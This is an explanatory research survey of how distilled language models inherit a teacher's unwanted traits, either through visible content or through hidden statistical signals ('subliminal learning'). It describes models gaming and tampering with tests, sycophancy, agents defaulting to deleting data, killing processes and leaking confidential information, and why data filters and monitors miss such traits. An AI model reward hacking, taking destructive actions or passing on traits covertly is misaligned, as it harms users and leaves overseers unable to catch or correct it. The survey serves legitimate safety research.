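# Telling visible content from hidden statistical signal when distilled models copy a teacher's misbehavior

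## Two explanations for an inherited behavior

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student learns either from text the teacher has written or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers use distillation to make small, cheap models out of large ones and to pass on skills such as step-by-step reasoning. The unit of training data is usually the rollout, which is one complete response to one prompt, including any visible reasoning before the answer. Students often pick up unwanted habits as well, and filtering those habits out of the rollouts before training does not reliably prevent this.

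*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) provides a clear case using coding problems. Each problem came with test cases, one of them wrong, so a program could pass every test only by making a special exception for the wrong one. The teacher was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's request) telling it to pass the tests even if that meant making such exceptions. The researchers discarded every response that made one, inspected the remaining responses by hand, and trained GPT-4o-mini on them without the system prompt. The resulting student gamed the tests more often than the original model had.

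The student could have inherited the behavior in two ways. One is through visible content in the training data. The filter checked only the final programs, and the reasoning before them still included a stated intention to pass the tests in 32% of the rollouts. The other is through a hidden statistical signal. The teacher and student were copies of the same model, and it is known that traits can pass between such copies through data in which a reader can find no sign of them.

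Gaming the tests is a form of reward hacking, which Anthropic describes as earning a high reward while violating the intent of the request. The reward is the score that a training process tries to raise. According to *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, coding agents in real training runs have learned to overwrite or tamper with test cases instead of writing correct code. People now also use the term more loosely, for taking shortcuts or fooling a user about how rigorous a solution is, even when no actual reward is involved.

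Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, fits the same description whenever the reward favors it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* treats it that way. One of its two training environments lets a model overwrite the tests for its code, and the other partly rewards a model for sycophancy in medical conversations. Sycophancy is harder to remove from a dataset than special-cased tests, however. A judge can look for special-casing in the code, but sycophancy lies in tone and emphasis, so there may be no single sentence to delete.

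### Meaning and pattern

In semantic inheritance, the student learns a trait from meaning in the data that a reader could in principle connect to the trait. In non-semantic inheritance, the student learns the trait from statistical patterns whose meaning is unrelated to the trait. These definitions are rather hard to apply.

Some cases are simple. One rollout in the coding study includes the line "I will ensure that the solution passes all given test cases", and a student that learns to focus on tests from such lines has learned from the meaning of the text. Habits of wording are harder to classify. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) had a teacher with a hidden fondness for Stalin answer everyday questions, and its answers repeatedly mentioned "forging ahead". One such answer would not make a reader suspicious, but a thousand might if the reader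 already had Stalin in mind.

Numbers are an even harder case. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) took number sequences from a teacher with a favorite animal and replaced them with independent random draws at the teacher's frequencies. In some small models, the student still picked up much of the preference. The signal is easy to extract, since an auditor can compute a frequency table in a second, but the auditor can't tell from the table that the teacher prefers, say, elephants.

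However, even a number can have a meaning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, point out that a cat-loving model may write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. They would call that a semantic shift, since it comes from an association the model learned from its training data. A non-semantic shift comes from accidental connections inside the model, which might result from its random starting weights, rounding errors or the way it packs many concepts into limited space.

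Hadley and Gultepe sort signals by their cause. *Covert Influence Between Language Models* (Shah, Chooi and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what a person can recover, as human-readable, model-readable, or "leakage", meaning a model-readable signal that a careful reader could partly decode after the fact. The two schemes can classify a signal differently. A surplus of nines, for example, has a meaningful cause, but very few readers would ever connect the nines to the cats. The words "in principle" in the definition of semantic inheritance have to cover cases like this. No experiment can test that condition exactly, because every experiment uses a particular reader.

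Both explanations probably apply in some cases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a teacher's bias often amounts to one fixed shift in its internal activity. That shift can have effects that would look the same in any model, such as cheerful remarks about cats, and effects specific to that model, such as a preference for certain digits. Ordinary prose from such a teacher could easily carry both.

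### The number experiments and a dispute over a name

Non-semantic inheritance is known as subliminal learning, a name that comes from a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues. Later papers describe the experiment similarly. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues short lists of numbers. In a sample from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the prompt gives 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 and the reply begins 654, 823, 571. The experimenters discard replies containing anything other than numbers in the requested format. They train a student on the remaining replies, starting from the same base model as the teacher and leaving out the system prompt, and then ask the student for its favorite animal.

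Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that students of the owl-loving teacher named owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Broad misalignment also passed through number lists, even after the experimenters had removed numbers with negative associations. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait in the data by using outside models as judges and by placing the data in a model's prompt, but neither method found it. The trait depended on a shared base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls* that it did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their own work shows that more than animal preferences can pass this way. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheats at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the untrained model.

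Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues complicated the picture by transferring a preference between model families. Their teacher, Google's Gemma 3 12B, gave brief answers to open-ended questions while covertly expressing love for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed open references using about a hundred keyword patterns per target. A second model, which was told the target and shown examples of covert answers, then rated each answer three times, and any answer that scored above zero even once was discarded. Students from the Qwen and OLMo families still came to favor the target. Most of the remaining answers looked ordinary. The most overt included one that gave gold as the color of joy (Catholicism) and one that called winter "a grey, tweed cloak" (the United Kingdom).

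Draganov and colleagues acknowledged that this "isn't strictly subliminal", because the text keeps its associations with the target. A commenter under their post preferred to reserve "subliminal learning" for "the thing that doesn't transfer across models" and suggested "subtle generalization" for results like these, comparing them to the coding study with its mentions of tests. Later papers have mostly used other names. Feng and colleagues, for example, call the effect phantom transfer, after a 2026 paper by Draganov and colleagues, and group it with subliminal learning as "covert influence". The commenter's term is still useful for inheritance through faint but meaningful cues that filters miss.

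People in that thread already disagreed about whether there are two mechanisms. One of the post's co-authors doubted it, suggesting that every training token might nudge the student in a slightly random direction. With ordinary data the nudges would cancel, and with data from a biased teacher they would add up, whether the data was numbers or prose. Another commenter replied that tweed cloaks are more popular in Britain, which is a fact about the world that any model can learn, whereas a link between owls and 087 may exist only inside one set of weights. Both seem to be right. The arithmetic of training may well be the same in both cases, but where the correlation comes from still determines which other models and which readers can pick it up.

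Later evidence supports the commenters' distinction but not their proposal to build it into the definition. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up studies trace the transfer across model families to subtle semantic cues. But Tang and colleagues have since found that preferences can pass through number sequences between models with different starting weights and even different architectures, though usually much more weakly than between copies of the same model. If subliminal learning were defined as transfer that does not cross between models, the definition would rule out that result, and changing the student's model could never test anything.

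### Other ways to get the same result

A student may misbehave after training on filtered data for reasons other than a faint cue or a hidden pattern. Google DeepMind's interpretability team encountered this problem while studying traits that its Gemini models inherit, and proposed seven hypotheses for why filtering works less well than expected. These include most of the alternatives that an experiment has to rule out.

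The most mundane explanation is that the filter missed mild examples of the trait, which are hard to detect, and the student generalized from them to the blatant version. Strictly speaking, this is semantic inheritance, and a lower filter threshold might prevent it.

Another possibility is that the student infers a character from its training data. Training would then select the assistant persona most consistent with all the data, including traits that no individual rollout displays. Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, tested one version of this idea. A Qwen student trained on a Gemma model's responses had picked up Gemma's tendency to express despair when users keep telling it that it is wrong. The student may have come to identify itself as Gemma, having learned in earlier training that Gemma tends to express despair. Conmy removed every response that mentioned Google,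 Gemma or related names and trained again. The new student no longer identified as Gemma, but it expressed just as much despair. The trait therefore did not depend on the student identifying as Gemma, though a persona could still form around something else.

The prompts may affect the student's behavior independently of the responses. A model trained only on trick questions might generalize strangely even if a flawless teacher had answered them. The prompts may also not cover the situation the evaluation tests, so the student does whatever it would have done anyway.

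A student model may have already picked up the trait in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Any teacher would then seem to transmit it. Conmy found that the Qwen base model showed a good deal of political censorship before any distillation, and so switched to a student from the Llama family, which showed almost none.

Finally, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) changes a model in ways that don't depend on the data's source. A model that normally declines to name a favorite religion may stop declining after training on thousands of curt answers, which raises its score for every religion. Changes in response length can also distort a measurement, since a longer response is more likely to include a gloomy remark. Conmy checked for this by scoring gloom per character, and the students of Gemma still scored higher than a student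 of a Llama model.

### What each explanation predicts

The two main explanations give different forecasts for four changes to the experiment.

| Change | If meaning carries the trait | If a non-semantic pattern carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a student from another model family on the same data | The trait still appears | The trait weakens sharply or vanishes |
| Remove or fix the meaning, keep the rest of the teacher's output | The trait fades | The trait persists |
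| Keep the prompts, have another model write the responses | The trait persists only if the new responses contain the same cues | The trait vanishes, even if the new responses mean the same |
| Show the data to a model in its prompt, without training | A capable reader can name the trait or begins to show it | The data has no such effect |

These are tendencies, and some are weaker than a table suggests. Tang and colleagues' results with number data already weaken the prediction about changing the model family. Removing content can also mislead, because an edit can disturb the hidden pattern along with the meaning. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppresses the hidden signal, so a trait that fades after editing could have depended on either the visible content or the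 hidden signal. Failures to transfer are weak evidence in general, because transfer can depend on how the student is trained. Using a single set of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, Feng and colleagues got a student that named cats 3% of the time when training could change all of its weights, and 87% of the time when training was limited to a very small add-on.

Which explanation is correct determines where a developer should focus when its best teacher model hacks tests or flatters users. If meaning carries the trait, better filters are worthwhile, such as a stronger judge or one that reads the reasoning as well as the final answer, though false alarms will remove some good data. If a non-semantic pattern carries it, no content filter will help, however capable. The commenter who suggested "subtle generalization" feared that even a monitor trained for the purpose might detect nothing if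 it came from a different base model. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced the data and testing that model directly for bad traits, neither of which depends on finding anything in the text.

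## Theory: why a hidden signal should depend on the student's own weights

The same list of numbers can pass on a love of owls to one student model and not to another because of how training turns an error in a model's output into a change in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about students that start from the teacher's weights. As Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Learning Through Noise*, one step of training on any of the teacher's outputs moves such a student toward the teacher or, at worst, sideways.

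### One training step

Suppose giving the teacher its trait changed the shared starting weights by a small amount D, a list with one entry per weight. For any set of inputs, let J be the matrix of how much each output changes per small change in each weight. Because D is small, the teacher's outputs on those inputs differ from the student's initial outputs by about JD.

The student now takes one step of gradient descent to shrink the squared error between its outputs and the teacher's. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's influence on the outputs. The student's weights therefore change by hJ′JD, where h is the step size and J′ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student moved toward the teacher, multiply this change by D, entry by entry, and add up the results:

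D′(hJ′JD) = h(JD)′(JD) = h‖JD‖²

That is h times the squared length of JD, which is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher and student show no difference on the chosen inputs.

If a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and D = (0.3, 0.1), the teacher's output is higher than the student's by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The student's weights change by 0.5h × (1, 2) = (0.5h, 1.0h). The dot product of this change with D is 0.15h + 0.10h = 0.25h, which equals h × 0.5².

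A student with different weights might have the same output error of 0.5 but sensitivities of (1, -4). Its weights move by (0.5h, -2h), and the product with D is 0.15h - 0.20h = -0.05h. This student reduces the same error on the same data by moving away from the teacher. With sensitivities of (1, -1), the product would be +0.10h, so a mismatch removes the guarantee but doesn't reliably reverse the effect. If the student's sensitivities are unrelated to the teacher's, the positive and negative contributions from many outputs tend to cancel. D also loses its meaning in another network, where the weight change that makes one model favor owls might have any effect.

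The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs are about, so it can cover number lists and data full of references to owls equally well. When a student that shares the teacher's starting weights acquires a trait, we therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether the trait came from the data's meaning or from a hidden pattern.

### Many steps, sampled text and other optimizers

Real training takes thousands of steps, and the sensitivities change as the weights move. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as local, applying only near the shared starting weights. It also points out that a bigger change in the teacher makes the difference in outputs easier to see, but takes the teacher out of the region where the student can reliably infer weights from outputs.

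Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured what happens over many training steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their small handwritten-digit classifier had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits using only the ten. The student started from the same weights and learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. The student's training steps pointed in a direction that improved digit classification 78% of the time, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

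Such a small number could easily be a by-product of something else, so Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each step. Accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the mechanism in the theorem drives the transfer, at least in this network. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result. It shows that part of the one-step alignment survives over many steps, although drift in the weights and interference between examples break the exact guarantee.

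The theorem's condition is sufficient, but it may be stricter than transfer requires. In similar digit experiments, Brockers and colleagues found that students with freshly randomized hidden layers could still learn from noise if they had enough extra outputs and their output layers matched the teacher's.

A student language model is usually trained on the tokens the teacher sampled, not on the teacher's probabilities. On average, these samples push the student in the same direction as the probabilities would, and the one-step product is also non-negative for the usual language-model loss. But each sample is mostly noise, so the student may need a great many of them.

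Most language-model training uses Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients, and the guarantee doesn't hold under that rescaling. Suppose the shared starting weights had sensitivities (1, -4), with D as before. The output difference is then -0.1, the plain step is (-0.1h, 0.4h), and its product with D is +0.01h, which is positive, as the theorem guarantees. An optimizer that moved both weights by the same amount would step by (-h, h), and the product would be -0.2h. The theorem therefore strictly covers only plain gradient descent, which some researchers could not get to work in language models.

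The most awkward gap is that the theory does not explain how a prompt relates to a change in weights. In the standard owl experiment, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its system prompt, so D is zero.

### Learning a steering vector

The best-developed candidate is a steering vector, a fixed direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to push its behavior one way. Adding a constant to a layer's activations is equivalent to changing a constant term in that layer's weights. If a system prompt acts roughly like a steering vector, then the prompted teacher has something like a D that the student can learn.

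Blank and colleagues tested this idea by comparing a teacher vector with a student vector. The teacher vector was the average difference between the model's activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral one, and the student vector was the average change that fine-tuning made. The two vectors grew more similar during training, but for students trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

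Blank and colleagues then removed the teacher vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, with the system prompt still in place, and the resulting data transmitted almost none of the trait. When they dropped the prompt and added the vector instead, the data transmitted the trait. Adding the student vector to the untrained model produced the preference without any fine-tuning. Undoing the change along that direction in a trained student removed more than half of the trait-related behavior. A substantial part remained, and they don't claim that the vector accounts for everything.

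The account also predicts which traits will fail to transmit. Blank and colleagues derived vectors for 16 animals and checked whether adding each one made the untrained model name the animal. In Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never did, and number lists from teachers prompted to love those animals didn't transmit the preference either. Peacocks were a partial exception, because the vector worked well but students needed ten passes through the data instead of two. Tang and colleagues found the same correlation between a vector's effect and transmission in the small Pythia models, but it disappeared once they accounted for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. So some traits may have failed to transmit only because the teacher's preference was weak.

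Numbers can carry a preference for cats because a vector that steers a model toward cats also changes its unrelated outputs. The vector would make any model talk about cats, but the activations it changes also feed into every other computation, such as the choice between two digits. The side effects depend on how a particular model arranges its concepts. Filtering removes the remarks about cats but leaves these side effects. A student that arranges its concepts the same way can reproduce the side effects by learning the vector, and it then acquires the preference for cats too.

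Blank and colleagues separated the two kinds of effect by steering teachers with random vectors. The students learned these vectors too, but showed no recognizable trait because the vectors had no meaning. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student. If learned associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives, carried the preference, the noise should have obscured them. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which suggests that accidental connections carry much of the preference.

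The evidence on different models is more mixed. Blank and colleagues found that a model's own vectors helped it predict its own biased number lists, while vectors from OLMo made Qwen's number lists harder to predict. This fits the theory that a hidden signal depends on the student's own weights. But the OLMo vectors also did not help with text that openly expressed the trait, where a shared meaning should have helped.

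Hadley and Gultepe raise a more direct objection. In their experiments, students of steered teachers imitated a steering vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the teacher had received it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, though they picked up the preference about as well or better. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Hadley and Gultepe built their vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues built theirs from the system prompt, and the two directions may differ. However, Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on data from prompted teachers, which is harder to explain by the choice of vector.

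The evidence is strong for teachers that really are steered. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) applied a vector at different depths in four models and found that the change in the student's activations moved to the matching depth. Subtracting the vector generally produced a shift in the opposite direction. They also froze the original model, trained a single vector on the number lists, and recovered something close to the original vector. When they added the recovered vector to the model's activations on neutral prompts, the model's responses described the hidden bias. So the data can contain a precise record of the teacher's trait, though extracting it this way requires the right model.

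### Which tokens carry the signal

Two earlier, narrower accounts locate the signal in the text or the vocabulary and mostly do not explain how a student turns it into a general preference.

Schrodi and colleagues trace the signal to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions where teachers with different preferences, such as one that loves owls and one that loves cats, would continue the same list with different numbers. According to Brockers and colleagues, these make up around 5% of the tokens and carry most of the signal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving them out of the training loss eliminates the effect. This is compatible with the steering-vector account, since a steering vector has to affect the output somewhere, and it would do so where the choice between two numbers is close.

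Token entanglement is a hypothesis about the output layer. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) argue that some unrelated tokens must overlap because a model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand internal dimensions to distinguish them. Raising the probability of "owl" therefore also raises that of, say, "087". Under this hypothesis, a teacher biased toward owls writes "087" slightly too often, and a student that learns to write "087" more often becomes more likely to name owls.

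Their most striking evidence involves no training. When they told Qwen that it loves the number 23, it named cats as its favorite animal 90% of the time, up from 1%. They also found that numbers entangled with an animal usually appeared more often in that animal's dataset than in others. But when they stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from sampling tokens with a probability below 5%, transfer fell from 60% to about 28%, so rare tokens evidently explain only part of the transfer.

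Schrodi and colleagues later removed entangled tokens from the data and still found transfer. Blank and colleagues add that a student trained on a cat lover's numbers never names cats as its least favorite animal, which it should sometimes do if training merely made the word "cat" more likely everywhere. I still would not discard the entangled-token hypothesis entirely.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students that learned from the teacher's probabilities, except that the trait's token was left out of the loss. The probabilities of the other tokens rose roughly in line with their overlap with the missing token, and artificially raising the overlapping tokens' probabilities was enough to give the student the trait. Entanglement therefore seems to be one of the channels for single-word preferences, at least when the student learns from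 the teacher's probabilities.

### Is it an artifact of the training method?

Most of these experiments fine-tune the student with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can have.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of this method. In their experiments, transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles), faded at high ranks, and disappeared under full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning, and reported that transfer required an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. They attributed this requirement to a few parameters with very large gradients,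 which under plain gradient descent outweigh the weak, consistent push along the teacher's vector.

Later results contradict both requirements. Feng and colleagues showed that the peak in the middle came from using one learning rate for every rank. Once they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred best. Full fine-tuning also produced transfer when given 500,000 distinct examples. At high ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 examples produced less transfer than two passes over 25,800. Similarly, plain gradient descent succeeded with 100,000 distinct examples but failed with 10,000 repeated ones over the same number of steps. Morgulis and Hewitt got transfer from steered teachers under full fine-tuning and, separately, under plain gradient descent. Tang and colleagues combined full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent in Pythia-160M, a very small language model,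 and the preference still transferred.

The need for distinct examples fits the idea that each sampled token is a noisy hint. An earlier post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026), connected this to divergence tokens. Many traits might explain a few of the teacher's unusual choices, but only the true one is consistent with all of them. Feng acknowledged that this doesn't explain why low ranks need so much less data.

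Nief and colleagues also found that their students showed the trait mainly when the system prompt at test time matched the one used in training, and this finding has held up better. A student trained under Qwen's default prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves 50% of the time under that prompt and 13% with an empty one, against a baseline of 9%. Applying the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Feng and colleagues trained and tested their students under the same default prompt, so their results can't show whether the trait depends on that match. The student may well learn something like a steering vector and add it only when the input contains familiar text.

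### What the accounts predict for the controls

Under all the accounts, the hidden signal should disappear when another model rewrites the responses. But under token entanglement, the trait could survive if the new responses happened to keep the teacher's token frequencies.

The three accounts differ more about a student from another model family. The one-step theorem guarantees neither that such a student will pick up the trait nor that it won't. On the steering-vector account, the vector's meaningful effects can transfer between families but its side effects mostly can't, so ordinary prose should transmit more than number lists do. On the entanglement account, transfer depends on whether the teacher's and student's output layers have similar overlaps. Weak transfer across families therefore doesn't prove that a reader could have found the trait in the data.

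Removing content is most likely to destroy the hidden signal too if a few divergence tokens carry it, because even a light edit could then be enough. Shuffling numbers between responses distinguishes the entanglement account from the divergence-token account, because it preserves the number frequencies that entanglement relies on but breaks the link between each divergence token and the text before it.

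Showing the data to a model in its prompt does not change its weights, so neither the one-step theorem nor the idea of a learned steering vector predicts any effect. Entanglement might predict one, since telling Qwen that it loves the number 23 had an effect, but that is a much stronger cue than showing a model a list of numbers.

In any of these controls, a student may fail to acquire the trait because it had too few distinct examples, a poorly chosen learning rate or a different system prompt at test time. To rule out these explanations, an experimenter can take a student that shares the teacher's starting weights, train it on the same amount of data, tune its settings just as carefully, and check that it acquires the trait.

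## Control teachers: separating an inherited trait from the effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can worsen a student's behavior even when its teacher had no bad trait to pass on, so comparing the student before and after training can't show that it inherited a trait from the teacher.

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, measured how large this effect can be in agents (models that act through tools such as a web browser). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary web navigation, with no harmful tasks. The model carried out 24% of the harmful web tasks in their test before fine-tuning and 62% afterwards. Much of the change seems to come from how responses begin. The original model opened every refusal in that test with "I cannot", while the fine-tuned model tended to open with a step of the task. When the researchers forced the fine-tuned model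 to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful task, along with many harmless ones. As *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes, the effect also depends on the choice of harmless examples, so there is no standard correction to subtract.

Comparing a student with its untrained baseline can also hide an inherited trait. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained a Qwen teacher to accept a risk of harm to people to achieve an operational goal, then distilled its answers to ordinary science questions into smaller models. A student from the Granite family avoided harm in 28% of test scenarios, up from 24% before training, which looks like a slight improvement. But a Granite student of the unmodified Qwen teacher avoided harm in 45%. Distillation alone had made the student more careful, and using the harm-accepting teacher cancelled most of that gain. A Ministral student also did better than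 its untrained baseline but worse than the student of the unmodified teacher.

A control teacher addresses both problems. It goes through the same steps as the real teacher without acquiring the trait, and the experimenter then compares the two teachers' students. Gisler and colleagues had a neutral teacher paraphrase sentences under the same procedure as their animal-loving teachers, so that any quirks of the procedure would affect both groups of students equally.

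### The deletion study

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied a preference for destructive actions and used two kinds of control teacher. They fine-tuned Llama 8B on 150 tasks that called for deletion, such as "Purge expired database records", aiming for a teacher that chose deletion at least 80% of the time on similar tasks.

This teacher then wrote 400 short plans in response to 60 safe prompts. None of the prompts called for deleting anything, but the teacher sometimes proposed it anyway. For example, when asked to record the outcome of an incident review, it planned to delete the review file. A keyword filter discarded every plan containing words such as "delete", "remove" or "purge", which left 145 plans on average. The student, a fresh copy of Llama 8B, trained on those.

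The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity. The student could choose a destructive action, such as removing the user, or a milder one, such as suspending the account or flagging it for review. The measure was how often the student's first real action was destructive.

For the random control, the teacher learned 150 random harmless tasks instead of the deletion tasks. Its student shows the general effect of distillation from a fine-tuned teacher. For the format-matched control, the teacher learned 150 tasks with the same format and total word count as the deletion tasks, but the correct action was always reversible. Its student shows the effect of training on that format.

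### Subtracting the controls

Dang and colleagues ran the comparison in two settings. In the single-turn setting, the student writes one plan, which is never executed. In the multi-turn setting, its tool calls run, and it receives each result before choosing its next step.

| Model | Single-turn: destructive first action | Multi-turn: destructive first action | Multi-turn: episode ends in destruction |
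|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 8B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the single-turn setting, the deletion teacher's student scored 34.3 points above the untrained model (35.5 versus 1.2), and the format-matched control scored 5.7 points above the untrained model (6.9 versus 1.2). So 5.7 of the student's 34.3 points are a generic effect of fine-tuning, and the remaining 28.6 are specific to the trait.

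With the random control, the trait-specific share is smaller, at 19.1 points, and 15.2 points are generic. Oddly, the looser control scores higher than the stricter one, probably because the format-matched teacher was not neutral. Training on reversible actions gave it a preference for them, which can also pass to students. On tasks that required deletion, a student of a teacher trained on reversible actions chose the reversible action in 82.7% of trials, against 1.0% for the untrained model. Such a student would probably delete less on ambiguous tasks too, and subtracting its score would then attribute too many points to the trait. The single-turn result therefore suggests that the trait accounts for between 19 and 29 points.

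The generic effect of fine-tuning seems to come from brevity. The untrained model writes plans of about 65 words with three or four tool calls, while the fine-tuned teachers write roughly ten words and make one call. A student that copies this style takes a single action immediately, whereas the untrained model might have looked into the account first. If that action is destructive, it counts against the student.

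In the multi-turn setting, where a student can use its first call to look around and still act later, the controls fall almost to the baseline. The generic effect is 4.9 - 3.2 = 1.7 points, and the trait-specific effect is 24.9 - 4.9 = 20.0 points. Using the random control instead gives 19.8, so the choice of control hardly matters. The total effect is smaller than in the single-turn setting, but this result is better evidence that the student inherited something. The figures for how episodes end separate the two effects less cleanly, since the format-matched control still exceeds the baseline by 4.8 of the 27.5 points.

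General damage to the student is unlikely to explain the rest. Its scores on knowledge and arithmetic tests stayed close to the original model's. On tasks where deletion was clearly off limits, such as an account under a legal hold, students deleted in 0 to 3% of trials in nearly every condition. They seem to have acquired a default for unclear cases while remaining able to follow a prohibition.

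The size of the effect also depends on the available actions, because a difference is hard to see when the untrained model has few alternatives to destruction. When Dang and colleagues offered only one alternative to the destructive actions, the untrained model chose destruction 77.2% of the time and the student 82.7%, a gap of 5.5 points. With five alternatives, the rates were 9.2% and 49.9%, a gap of 40.7 points.

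### How closely a control has to match

Tang and Yen found in a pilot experiment that format mattered. They trained one model to have an undesirable personality by having it agree or disagree with short statements, and trained a format control on statements unrelated to safety or personality. When answering directly, the original model accepted harm in 47% of scenarios, the model with the undesirable personality in 74%, and the format control in 65%. The control thus reproduced 68% of the shift. When the models reasoned before answering, it reproduced 59%.

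Tang and Yen therefore dropped the agreement format and trained their teachers to continue descriptions of a situation. The new format control learned conventions such as giving distances in metres and putting the date before the title. Its willingness to accept harm did not differ significantly from the original model's.

A second agent study shows how much the conclusion can depend on the control. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write rollouts in which an agent does something harmful while completing its task, such as killing another agent's process. Gemini then removed the harmful steps. After training on the cleaned rollouts, Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in 24.6% of runs of a test scenario, up from 4.6% before.

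One of Dixit's control models was trained on ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples, and leaked in 7.3% of runs. By that comparison, 17.3 of the 20 points come from the way Gemini produced the data. Another control was trained on rollouts that Gemini had written as harmless from the start, and it leaked in 15.5% of runs. By this closer comparison, only 9.1 points come from the harmful origin of the cleaned data, and the estimate of the generic part is more than three times as large.

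Even the closer match was imperfect, because only the prompt for harmful rollouts included a request for tools that monitor resources. The cleaning step didn't change the system messages, which list all the available tools, so the cleaned data could still contain a visible trace of the harmful version. Dixit found nothing suspicious in the tool names, however. A control teacher can show that a trait came from the teacher or its instructions, but not whether the trait was passed on through the meaning of the data or through a hidden pattern in it.

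### Three seeds, three different students

The 35.5% in the deletion study is the average of three runs with different random seeds, which scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. With 500 trials per run, chance variation in testing can account for only a few points of that spread, so most of it comes from real differences between the three trained students.

All three runs scored above the untrained model's 1.2%, so some effect is likely, but its size is uncertain. The standard deviation between runs is 25.6 points, and a conventional 95% confidence interval for the mean would extend from below zero to about 99%. The gap over the average format-matched control was 1.9 points for the weakest seed and 53 points for the strongest, so a team that had run only the weakest seed might well have reported a null result.

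Dang and colleagues added a language model as an auditor to catch what the keyword filter had missed. It removed only one rollout, which contained a call to purge some records, yet the weakest student's rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Such a small change in the data more likely altered the outcome of an unstable training process than taught the student to delete things. Comparing one student before a filter with one student after it is therefore very weak evidence of whether the filter works.

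An earlier version of the study shows why small tests need caution. It used 20 ambiguous tasks and put the Llama student's deletion rate at 100%. Two side experiments need similar caution. In one, students of a teacher that favored the shell command chmod, which changes file permissions, used it first on 30% of 20 tasks, compared with 5% for both the random control and the untrained model. In the other, on the TerminalBench set of command-line tasks, a student chose the most permissive setting first on 2 of 26 tasks, which the researchers could not distinguish from noise.

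In number experiments, Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating the data affected transfer much more than the seed for training the student. Training ten students on one dataset would therefore make the results look more precise than they are. Experimenters need to repeat the whole pipeline from the teacher onward, for the controls as well as the student of interest.

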